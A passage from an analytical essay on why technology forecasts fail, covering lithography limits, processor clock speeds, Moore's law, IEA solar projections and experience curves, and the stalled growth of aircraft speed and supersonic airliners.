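Henderson argues that these forecasts failed because people who spend years refining one design stop noticing the assumptions built into it and mistake its present performance for an absolute limit. She adds that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, historians could have said that the Rayleigh criterion made the outcome predictable. A forecast can come true even when its reasoning is wrong. Hubbert, for example, correctly dated the American oil peak using an estimate of total recoverable oil that was too low.

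Her study shows that a calculation from a law of physics can depend heavily on assumptions about customers and suppliers. It covers only one industry, in which forecasts had conspicuously failed, so it can't establish how often announced limits hold.

### Later limits, and one that engineers could have calculated

Experts kept moving the limit as machines approached it. According to SemiWiki, X-ray lithography rested on the assumption that optical lithography could not go below 250 nm. Henderson reported in 1994 that experts had put the limit at about 200 nm, so at the industry's pace optical lithography would need replacing within three or four years. Griff Resor later described a roadmap that "didn't last long", in which optical lithography would end after the 130 nm generation. Chip makers eventually used 193 nm light to print lines about 40 nm wide.

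Companies that believed these limits spent heavily on rival methods, and IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. The rival methods had long offered finer resolution. Pease recalls that researchers used an electron beam to draw lines less than 100 nm wide in 1960, and a 10 nm feature three years later. But a fine electron beam took too long to draw a whole wafer's patterns, and X-ray machines needed fragile masks and a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, to produce the X-rays.

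As optical lithography improved, the technologies meant to replace it also had to print smaller features. Designers of the first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1,000 to 1,500 nm, but by 1994 X-ray machines had to reach about 100 nm to replace optical ones.

An engineer in 1977 could have calculated a much better bound by putting the most favourable values physics allows into the same formula. With 240 nm light, an aperture of 1 and a k₁ of 0.25, the smallest feature is 60 nm, one twenty-fourth of the limit the experts announced. Even smaller features were possible in principle, because an aperture of 1 is the maximum only with air between the lens and the wafer, and microscopists had long exceeded it by putting a drop of oil under the lens.

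No one could have predicted from the bound when lens makers would get close to it, or whether they ever would. A careful forecaster could have said only that the limit lay somewhere from 1,400 nm down to 60 nm or less. Even that wide range would have been enough reason to question a billion-dollar programme that depended on the upper end.

Abbe's limit still holds, but it applies only to a single exposure. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es explain in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that chip makers using 193 nm light got finer patterns by dividing one layer among several masks and exposing the wafer repeatedly. Each extra exposure takes time and money, so changing the light source eventually became worthwhile.

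### When one technology replaces another

Many writers on innovation describe progress as a series of S-curves. One technology improves quickly and then nears its ceiling, while its successor starts from a lower level, overtakes it and rises to a higher ceiling. Richard Foster, a management consultant, argued in 1986 that managers can use physics to predict the first ceiling, and Henderson wrote partly to dispute that claim.

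The experts of 1977 were right that radiation of a much shorter wavelength would eventually take over printing the finest features, but they were wrong about the date by decades. Researchers began working on EUV lithography in the 1980s, when they called it soft X-ray lithography, and chip makers started volume production with it in 2018 and 2019. Manufacturers still print most layers of an advanced chip with longer-wavelength light.

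Companies can also see different limits in the same old technology. Clayton Christensen, a business scholar at Harvard, studied disk-drive makers in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). A drive's head reads and writes the magnetic pattern on the disk. Manufacturers machined the early heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and later made thin-film heads with methods borrowed from chip production. IBM introduced thin-film heads in 1979, while several competitors kept improving ferrite heads for years.

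Christensen found that components did follow S-curves, but that the curve for the same component flattened at a much higher level in some firms than in others. He suggested that progress stopped partly because engineers expected the technology to mature and moved their effort elsewhere. A forecaster who fits a ceiling to one company's results may therefore be measuring the point at which that company reduced its effort rather than the technology's limit.

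In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis questioned whether a technology's performance follows a single S-curve. They traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets and found long periods without improvement, followed by sudden jumps. The curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes not at all.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. It measured each technology by its best commercial product. On average, magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months, while incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years.

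They also held back the last five years of data for each technology and tested how well several models forecast them. Their model predicted the time until a technology's next jump and the size of that jump. The table shows the median errors as multiples, converted from a logarithmic scale. An error of 1.3 means that the typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.3.

| Forecasting method | Median error, as a multiple |
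|---|---|
| Jumps and waits | 1.22 |
| No improvement at all | 1.27 |
| Logistic curve | 1.31 |
| Exponential growth | 1.57 |

Assuming no progress for five years worked better than either smooth curve. Many of these technologies typically went four or five years without a jump, which helps explain the result. The table shows the simplest version of each method. When Sood and colleagues added information such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors, the error of their own model fell to 1.14. That version was best, or tied for best, for ten technologies. Its error was zero for five of them, presumably because the model predicted no jump and none occurred.

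No method predicted the rapid change in LED lamps, and every forecast was off by at least a factor of three on average. The measure also tends to move in jumps, because the best product on the market can improve only when a company releases a new one. Still, the data are a good reason not to interpret a few flat years as saturation, since incandescent lamps often went two decades without improving and then improved again.

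### Clock speed: a limit that held

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles, or steps, it completes each second. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 million cycles a second (66 MHz) in 1993, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in November 2004, a doubling about every two years. In June 2001, Intel announced an experimental transistor that it expected to allow speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007. But its processors ran at about 3 GHz in 2007, and its fastest desktop chip in 2024 reached 6.2 GHz only in short bursts.

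Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 how transistors could become smaller and faster without overheating. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 times its former size, capacitance falls by the same factor and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. The table shows why the voltage has to fall too.

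| After shrinking to 0.7 of the size | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

Engineers call the middle column Dennard scaling, under which each generation of chips is faster and denser but no hotter. Without the voltage reduction, heat per unit of area doubles with each generation.

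The supply voltage could not keep falling because a transistor leaks some current even when it is off. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which designers have to lower along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. Lowering the threshold increases leakage steeply, because at room temperature an ordinary transistor needs at least 0.06 volts of threshold for every tenfold reduction in leakage. By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for much of a chip's power use, so designers held the supply voltage near 1 volt. At that voltage, any large increase in clock speed would have produced more heat than an ordinary cooler could remove.

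The 60-thousandths figure comes from the heat energy of the electrons, so it depends on temperature and constants of nature. Dennard's group noted in 1974 that leakage would not improve as transistors shrank, unlike everything else. Engineers could have estimated when Dennard scaling would end. Many chips ran at 3.3 volts in the mid-1990s. If designers needed to stay above about 1 volt to control leakage, and each generation cut the voltage by 30%, they had a little over three generations left. At two to three years per generation, scaling would end between about 2001 and 2005.

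That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the 1-volt floor was a matter of judgement at the time. But people in the industry saw the danger. In February 2001, four months before Intel made its 20 GHz forecast, Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger warned that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor.

Better lenses could raise the numerical aperture, but no supplier could change how leakage depends on temperature in an ordinary transistor. New materials and transistor shapes brought leakage closer to the theoretical minimum, but not below it. Much colder chips would leak less, but cooling them would be impractical in most computers. An engineer judging an announced limit can therefore check which of its terms are constants and which depend on current manufacturing.

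Chip makers responded to the limit on clock speed by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip, so the amount of computing a chip could do was still able to grow. Programs that could divide their work among the cores continued to run faster, while others gained much less.

### Moore's law in 2026

In 1965 Moore forecast how many components a chip would hold. He recalled in 1995 that he had simply extended a line for another decade, which implied a thousandfold increase. He expected that by 1975 components would be cheapest when a single chip held about 64,000 of them. In 1975 he lowered his forecast of future growth to a doubling every two years.

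People have since applied the name "Moore's law" to density, speed and cost, so whether the law still holds depends on which quantity is meant. They also disagree about the rate. Sood and colleagues point out that doubling every year gives a thousandfold improvement in a decade, while doubling every 18 months gives only a hundredfold.

Transistor count has kept doubling every two years if we count everything in one package, from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 208 billion in Nvidia's Blackwell processor in 2024. Nvidia says Rubin, the processor it presented in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in its H100 of 2022.

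But the H100 was a single piece of silicon, while Blackwell and Rubin each join two large pieces. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits the size of each piece. Even if all of Rubin's transistors are on its two main pieces, the number per piece has only about doubled in four years.

*Density*, the number of transistors per unit of area, is now growing much more slowly. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began volume production with its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025 and claims at least 15% more density for a typical chip than with the version of its 3-nanometre process that it introduced about two years earlier. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double. The circuits that do calculations are still shrinking faster than this, but memory cells on the same chips have hardly shrunk in recent generations. (The "2 nanometres"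 is only a product name and does not measure any feature on the chip.)

The cost per transistor may have stopped falling more than a decade ago. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, estimated that the cost of 100 million logic gates had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Chip makers do not publish these costs, and other estimates show a slow decline. If Shah is right, buyers can still get processors with twice as many transistors every two years, but pay about twice as much for the silicon. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, so the part about cost would have ended while transistor counts were still growing.

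## Solar power: official forecasts of levelling growth

### The projections and what happened

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, publishes long-range projections every year in its World Energy Outlook. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the solar capacity added worldwide each year alongside the projection from each edition. Actual additions climb steeply, while each projection starts from the latest figure and stays almost level. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017), he says every edition since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

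The table compares several editions with later figures. Capacity is the power that panels deliver in full sun, measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. The earliest comparison is from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), on Greenpeace's news site Unearthed. The other projections are from PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot* and three pv magazine articles, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

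| Edition | Main projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW added |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Passed in January 2015 |
| 2012 | Just over 600 GW in total by 2035 | Passed in about 2020 |
| 2014 | 930 GW in total by 2040 | Passed by 2022 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | Above that level in 2015 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

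Some sources report the rated power of the panels and others report the smaller amount of power that can reach the grid, but this difference is far too small to explain the gaps. Additions grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2024, doubling every two and a half years. By the end of 2024 the world had about 2,200 GW of solar capacity.

Small differences in the growth rate caused much of the error. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA had expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by an average of 38%. After a decade, capacity is 5.7 times as large if it grows by 19% a year and 25 times as large if it grows by 38%.

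*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the solar projections second in its list of S-curves that forecasters announced too early. It also wrongly claims that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Creutzig gives yearly growth rates from 20% to 72%, so a forecaster could easily have mistaken one slow year for the start of saturation.

The agency's critics have not always done better. Greenpeace's scenarios of 2007 to 2010 were also too low, although the organisation had reason to favour solar. In 2017, researchers at LUT University in Finland published a scenario with 3,513 GW of solar capacity by 2025. To reach it, the world would have had to add about 1,300 GW in 2025, more than twice the annual record. The scenario described a path to an energy system without fossil fuels, so its designers could also say that it was not a forecast.

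Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* finds that in its 1979 and 1990 projections, the US Energy Information Administration expected solar to grow sooner than it did, but its projections from 2000 onwards were consistently too low. After twenty years of disappointing growth, the agency may well have become cautious just as panels were getting cheap.

### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The IEA replies that its critics misunderstand the Outlook. A spokesman said in DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) that it contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats that none of the agency's scenarios is a forecast. Most of the main projections in the table come from the New Policies Scenario, which included existing measures and announced government commitments.

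Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, gave a fuller defence in November 2015. He said the agency looks at government support on the day it makes a projection and raises the numbers the next year if support increases. He also pointed out that solar supplied only about 0.1% of the world's energy. He said the solar numbers in the agency's climate scenario, which assumes strong support, were "on the dot".

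The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) allows a test of this defence because it projects solar generation under three levels of policy. It projected 282 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) for 2020 if governments added nothing to their existing policies, 332 TWh in the main scenario and 376 TWh under strong climate policy. By the IEA's later count, panels generated about 820 TWh in 2020. The three projections spanned 94 TWh, and actual generation was about 444 TWh above the highest. It was already close to the 846 TWh that the main scenario projected for 2035.

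Later climate scenarios were also too low. According to Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, additions in the 2016 scenario averaged 74.3 GW a year and rose to 110 GW in 2040. The world added 74 GW in 2016, and annual additions passed 110 GW before 2021. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who reviewed the editions from 1993 to 2022, write in pv magazine that additions in the 2022 net-zero scenario peak at 657 GW in 2040, only 11% above the 593 GW added in 2024.

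Birol has a point about policy. The 2012 edition included China's target of 50 GW by 2020, and China had about 250 GW by then because its government kept raising the target. No one could fairly expect a scenario based on existing policy to include those later decisions. But governments raised their targets partly because panels had become cheaper, so a scenario that holds policy fixed while costs fall assumes that governments will not respond to lower prices.

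Hoekstra argued similarly in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that if the scenarios were right about existing policy, governments must have added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, pointed out another contradiction. The main scenario assumed that governments would renew their policies when they expired. If those policies had produced rapid growth for a decade, it is hard to see why keeping them would stop growth at once.

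The reply also can't explain errors in the agency's real forecasts. The IEA publishes a separate five-year forecast for renewable power. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Renewable electricity set to grow 40% globally by 2022* reports that in 2017 the agency expected another 920 GW of renewables of all kinds by 2022. The actual increase was at least a quarter higher, according to figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency.

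The distinction between scenarios and forecasts is a fair answer to anyone who treats the scenarios as failed predictions, but it does not excuse a model whose projections were too low under every level of policy. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, accepts the distinction but adds that a scenario must be plausible to be useful. A ministry planning power lines needs to know roughly how much solar power to expect, whether the publisher calls the number a scenario or a forecast.

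Some critics suspect political motives, and Hans-Josef Fell of the Energy Watch Group told DW that the agency reflects its member governments' commitment to fossil fuels. The same 2010 edition did overestimate nuclear capacity in 2017 by more than 110 GW. Koomey suggests instead that the model may contain arbitrary limits on how much of a grid's power can come from the sun and wind. He and colleagues had found three layers of such limits in an American government model. Those limits held back wind power even in simulations with high carbon taxes.

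### How costs fall with experience

The projections underrated the experience curve, the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936, and people often call it Wright's law. If Q is cumulative production and c is the cost of one unit,

c = c₀ · (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

where c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was Q₀. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, production has multiplied by 1,024 and the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of where it started.

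Creutzig puts the historical fall in solar panel costs at about 23% per doubling, and Koomey gives 20% to 25%. After ten doublings, a 20% fall each time would leave about 11% of the original cost, while a 25% fall would leave about 6%.

Installed capacity doubles quickly while a technology is young. Going from 1 GW to 2 GW takes one extra gigawatt and lowers cost by the same percentage as going from 1,000 GW to 2,000 GW. The early subsidies in Germany, Japan and California therefore led to large cost reductions with few panels, and buyers everywhere then paid the lower price.

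Lower costs attract more buyers, whose orders add to cumulative production and lower costs again. Suppose that yearly additions are proportional to c^(−ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, as in the arithmetic for early computers. Since cost is proportional to Q^(−b),

yearly additions ∝ Q^(b·ε)

When b·ε is 1, additions grow in proportion to the total, so growth is exponential. With b at 0.32, ε must be about 3.1 for this to happen. If ε is only 1, each doubling of the total raises additions by just 25%, so the relative growth rate falls steadily. The feedback between cost and deployment therefore does not by itself guarantee exponential growth.

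From 2017 to 2024, the world's total solar capacity grew 5.5 times, from 402 GW to about 2,200 GW, and yearly additions grew 6 times. If falling prices had caused all of this growth, ε would have been about 3.3. The real response to price was probably weaker, since governments also supported solar and new countries began to buy it.

Additions can stay level only if ε is zero or something else cancels the effect of lower prices. Koomey considers a case in which additions stay near 100 GW a year for two decades, as in the main scenarios of 2017 and 2018. The total would grow from 402 GW to about 2,400 GW, or 2.6 doublings. If the cost fell by 20% with each doubling, it would fall by 44% overall, yet annual additions would not rise.

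Solar growth could slow because panels in one region all produce most around midday, so each new one adds power when it is already plentiful and cheap. Grid connections and permits can also run short. When Creutzig's team included falling panel costs in a model of the world's energy system, solar supplied between 30% and 50% of electricity in 2050. The result depended heavily on the minimum panel cost they assumed, and Creutzig expects the cost of storage to determine how far solar spreads.

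An experience curve also does not prove that production causes the fall in cost. Much the same curve would appear if research or cheaper silicon lowered the price and the lower price then increased production. *Electricity in international comparison* contrasts solar with French nuclear power, whose costs rose as France built more reactors, and attributes the difference partly to the simplicity of solar panels.

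### Putting error bars on the trend

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how far such cost trends can be trusted. They used cost histories of 53 technologies and modelled each as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so after a year when the cost is higher than expected, the forecast starts from that higher cost and doesn't return to the old trend line.

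If the shocks are independent, the typical error of a forecast made τ years ahead is

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock and m is the number of years of data behind the estimated trend. The first term comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

The table uses values close to those for solar panels, with costs falling by 10% a year and K equal to 0.15. An error of 1.7 means that the true cost will be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two thirds of the time.

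| Years ahead | Forecast cost, % of today's | Error with 30 years of data | Error with 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 35 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

After twenty years, the range of possible panel costs is wide, but with thirty years of data it runs from 5% to 29% of today's cost. Even near the top of that range, panels would cost less than a third of what they do now.

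Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from many past dates. For each date, they estimated the trend from the preceding five years, forecast up to twenty years ahead and compared the result with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicted, once the researchers allowed for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. Such shocks make the errors larger than those in the table. The test is limited because it left out technologies that had shown no clear improvement, and a forecaster can't always tell in advance which technologies belong in that group.

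Their model depends on time, while the experience curve depends on production. The two give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. If additions to solar capacity level off, the experience curve implies that costs will fall more slowly each year.

Rupert Way and colleagues applied the same kind of error bars to experience curves in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022). They first checked 2,905 projections of solar power costs from other energy models, covering 2010 to 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, while costs actually fell 15% a year, so the bias was not peculiar to the IEA.

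Way and colleagues then calculated the cost of three possible energy systems and found that a fast switch to solar, wind and batteries would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels. However, they chose the speed of deployment for each scenario and forecast only the resulting costs. In the fast scenario, solar keeps growing exponentially for about another decade before it slows. Their error bars therefore show the uncertainty in the cost of panels if people install them at that speed, and give little indication of how likely people are to do so.

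### Countries that slow down

The best evidence for a slowdown comes from individual countries. In *National Growth Dynamics of Wind and Solar Power Compared to the Growth Required for Global Climate Targets* (2021), Aleh Cherp and colleagues fitted S-curves to each country's share of electricity from solar and wind to find countries that had already passed their fastest growth. At its fastest, solar typically gained 0.6% of a country's total electricity supply per year, and onshore wind gained 0.8%. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, solar has to gain more than 1.4% of the world's electricity supply per year.

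Cherp and colleagues also found that countries which started later moved through the early stages faster but had not reached higher maximum growth rates. This counts against relying on the experience curve, because the later countries could buy much cheaper panels. It suggests that something other than panel prices, such as grids, land or political opposition, limits growth within a country.

The researchers reported the fastest growth so far instead of a ceiling, and so avoided most of the identifiability problem that made early population forecasts fail. But growth can speed up again. Germany added about 8 GW of solar in 2012 and less than 2 GW in 2015, after it cut its subsidies. An S-curve fitted in 2015 would have looked nearly complete, yet Germany added more than 15 GW in 2024. Italy has recovered less. It added over 9 GW in 2011, under 0.5 GW in 2014 and under 7 GW in 2024.

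Solar generation rose by 474 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the energy research group Ember. That is two and a half times the typical national maximum of 0.6% that Cherp and colleagues found. So 0.6% was not a limit, though one year at the higher rate does not show that the world can sustain it for decades.

*Electricity in international comparison* reaches a more optimistic result by comparing the combined share of solar and wind with the share of all other sources. It finds that this ratio has grown roughly exponentially for about 25 years in Germany, the European Union, the United States, China, India and the world. The ratio would grow this way if the combined share followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% of electricity, but the paper assumes that ceiling rather than estimating it. Adding wind to solar can also hide a slump in one of them, so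 Germany's lost years of solar construction hardly show in the ratio.

Solar can grow exponentially worldwide even while its growth slows in many countries. Suppose a new group of countries takes up solar every four years, and each group is three times as large a market as the one before. Each group follows an S-curve and levels off, but the world's additions still triple every four years, or grow by 32% a year, because the newest group always outweighs the ones that are slowing.

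This can continue only while larger markets remain. If the first group has a market of 1 unit and the whole world has 121, then five groups of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units make up the whole market. A forecaster who looked only at the world total would see steady exponential growth until the last group began to slow, while one who looked only at the early countries would expect saturation more than a decade too soon.

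China may be the last very large group. It installed more than half of the world's new panels in 2024. Birol, quoted in PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*, expects India, Southeast Asia and Latin America to lead the growth in energy demand after China, but says none of them alone can replace China.

### Whether growth is slowing now

The world added 380 GW of solar in the first half of 2025, according to Ember, up from 232 GW in the same period of 2024. Much of the increase came from China, where developers rushed to finish projects before less favourable pricing rules began in June. They connected 93 GW in May alone, and construction then fell sharply. China's additions for the whole year rose 14%, from 277 GW in 2024 to about 315 GW, by its official count. The Chinese solar industry association expected only 180 to 240 GW in 2026.

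In May 2025 the industry group SolarPower Europe forecast that the world would add 655 GW of solar capacity that year, about 10% more than in 2024. Yearly additions had grown by an average of 32% a year since 2015, so their growth does appear to be slowing. Growth in solar generation has not slowed yet. It was 29% in 2024 and 31% in the first half of 2025, partly because generation includes the output of all the panels installed in earlier years.

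Annual additions have levelled off before, in 2018, when China cut its subsidies and the world total was about 500 GW. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so if 2018 had been that point, the ceiling would have been about 1,000 GW, which the world passed in 2022. The same reasoning applied to a levelling at the end of 2025 would give a ceiling of nearly 6,000 GW, and that estimate would be no more reliable.

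pv magazine reports that in the Current Policies Scenario of the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2025, annual solar additions stall near their 2024 level and average 540 GW until 2035. This is the agency's most cautious scenario, and Hoekstra has charted the same flat shape in editions going back to 2002. But the agency now gives a specific reason for the stall, the growing difficulty of fitting so much solar power into electricity grids.

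The new projection is also easier to reconcile with the experience curve. Adding 540 GW a year for eleven years would raise the total from 2,200 GW to about 8,100 GW, or 1.9 doublings. At 20% per doubling, the cost would fall by 34%. The agency expects a fall of about 40% by 2035, according to PV Tech. Its forecast of level additions now depends on grids, storage and new demand failing to keep up with cheaper panels, rather than on ignoring the fall in cost. This claim can be checked country by country.

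## Aircraft speed and nuclear power: growth that stopped earlier than forecast

Growth in aircraft speed and American nuclear power stopped far below what official forecasters expected. Aircraft became more expensive as engineers made them faster, and reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them, whereas solar panels became cheaper as companies made more of them.

### The airspeed record

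The table gives the official speed record for crewed aircraft, excluding rocket planes, at the end of each decade.

| End of | Record, km/h | Multiple of the record ten years earlier | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 77 | | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1919 | 204 | 2.6 | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1929 | 576 | 2.8 | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1939 | 755 | 1.3 | Piston engine and propeller |
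| 1949 | 1,080 | 1.4 | Jet |
| 1959 | 2,456 | 2.3 | Jet |
| 1969 | 3,332 | 1.4 | Jet |
| 1979 | 3,530 | 1.1 | Jet |

The aircraft speed record doubled every ten years on average from 1909 to 1959. The crew of a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, set the last record in July 1976, and nobody has beaten it since. A forecaster who extended the trend from 1959 would have expected about 8,000 km/h in 1976 and 255,000 km/h in 2026, which is 72 times the actual record.

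Propeller aircraft had neared their limit much earlier. A propeller wastes more and more of the engine's power as its tips approach the speed of sound. A German pilot reached 755 km/h in a piston-engined aircraft in 1939, and by 2017 the fastest piston-engined aircraft was only 13% faster. Jets do not need a propeller, so the overall speed record kept rising after the war. A forecast in 1939 that aircraft were near their maximum speed would therefore have been correct only for those with propellers.

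The SR-71 had turbojets, which compress incoming air with spinning blades. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the engines ramjets, which compress air using the aircraft's own speed. At top speed, the SR-71's engines did work partly as ramjets.

### What forecasters expected around 1960

In 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, extended a chart of the fastest speeds people had reached. The chart in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from his essay, runs from a runner at 10 miles an hour through horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets. The line curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and Stine concluded that crewed vehicles could reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

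The US Air Force's research office had drawn the chart in 1953. By Stine's account, its officers used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Stine saw that the speed of every kind of vehicle had levelled off, and that the overall line kept rising only because people invented new kinds. But he assumed that the next invention would arrive on schedule, though he admitted he had no idea what it would be.

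Stine's result was already known to be physically impossible, since nothing can travel faster than light. In 1982 the human speed record was still the roughly 39,900 km/h that the crew of Apollo 10 reached in 1969. Broderick (1996), a writer who asked Stine about the forecast, reported on a mailing list that Stine did not back down.

Aircraft manufacturers made more modest forecasts that also failed. In about 1960, the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg wrote in *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* that they expected long flights to be supersonic within ten years. They had some reason to distrust cautious forecasts, because American air traffic had reached twice the level that a public agency forecast in 1950 for seven years later.

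Many others in the industry agreed with them. According to Hansard (1959), the record of Britain's Parliament, a government committee recommended detailed design work on two supersonic airliners, including one that would carry 150 people from London to New York at twice the speed of sound. In 1961, the American manufacturer Douglas forecast a market for hundreds of even faster airliners, according to AirVectors, an aviation history site.

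The highest sales forecasts came later in the decade. FlightGlobal reports that forecasts presented to an airline conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250 Concordes. At about the same time, *The Supersonic Transport – The Sonic Boom and You*, by Powers and Power of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put the potential market at up to 1,200 aircraft. The FAA was running the American supersonic programme.

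Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. The conference forecast was 89 times too high and the British manufacturer's 18 times. The Soviet Tu-144, the only other supersonic airliner to enter service, carried passengers for less than a year.

Boeing staff were so sure supersonic travel was coming that they expected their new 747 to end up carrying freight. They made its deck wide enough for two shipping containers side by side, but it became a very successful passenger aircraft.

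### Heat and the time saved

An aircraft's Mach number, M, is its speed divided by the speed of sound. When air comes to rest against the nose or inside an engine intake, its energy of motion turns into heat. If the outside air has a temperature of T, in kelvins, the air that has stopped has a temperature of

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

The 0.2 is a constant for air. Because M is squared, doubling the speed quadruples the rise in temperature. At the heights where supersonic aircraft cruise, T is about 217 K, or −56 °C. The table also gives the cruising time for 5,500 km, roughly the distance from London to New York.

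| Mach number | Temperature of stopped air | Cruising time | Time saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −25 °C | 6 h 5 min | |
| 2 | 117 °C | 2 h 35 min | 3 h 30 min |
| 2.7 | 260 °C | 1 h 55 min | 40 min |
| 3.2 | 388 °C | 1 h 37 min | 18 min |

Goodmanson and Romberg wrote that steel and titanium have to replace aluminium at speeds slightly above Mach 2. Concorde's designers stayed close to Mach 2 and used aluminium. The American airliner was supposed to fly at Mach 2.7, and Powers and Power expected its surface to reach about 260 °C, so its builders chose titanium, which is more expensive and harder to work. The extra speed would have saved passengers another 40 minutes in theory, but less in practice, because a faster aircraft spends longer climbing and accelerating.

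A faster airliner can also make more flights, which spreads its purchase price over more passengers. But Goodmanson and Romberg's figures show no such gain beyond Mach 2. They assumed that a Mach 2 airliner would average 960 knots for eight hours a day, and a Mach 3 airliner 1,260 knots for only six. The slower aircraft would therefore fly slightly farther each day.

Heat also stopped the growth of processor clock speeds, but aircraft designers had more ways to work around it. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. In 2004 NASA flew the uncrewed X-43A, whose engine took its oxygen from the atmosphere, at 10,870 km/h. Aircraft could still be made faster, but few customers would pay for the extra speed.

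### Fuel, sonic booms and the value of an hour

Supersonic aircraft lose energy to the shock waves they create. Concorde's drag in cruise was about a seventh of its weight, compared with about a seventeenth for a 747. Its engines were very efficient at Mach 2, which partly offset this. Concorde still burned roughly as much fuel as a 747 on an Atlantic crossing, but had about 100 seats instead of 350 or more, so it used three or four times as much fuel per passenger.

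The shock waves reach the ground as a sonic boom, which people hear along the whole supersonic part of the route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the FAA tested public reaction by flying aircraft that made eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the American programme, 73% of the residents polled at the end felt they could learn to tolerate the booms. But more than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass.

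Designers could not easily make the aircraft both quiet and profitable. A heavier aircraft carries more passengers but makes a louder boom. The American design grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and its expected boom rose well above the level in the Oklahoma tests. The FAA nevertheless based many of its market estimates on supersonic flights over land, and then banned commercial aircraft from making booms over land in 1972. (President Donald Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban in 2025.)

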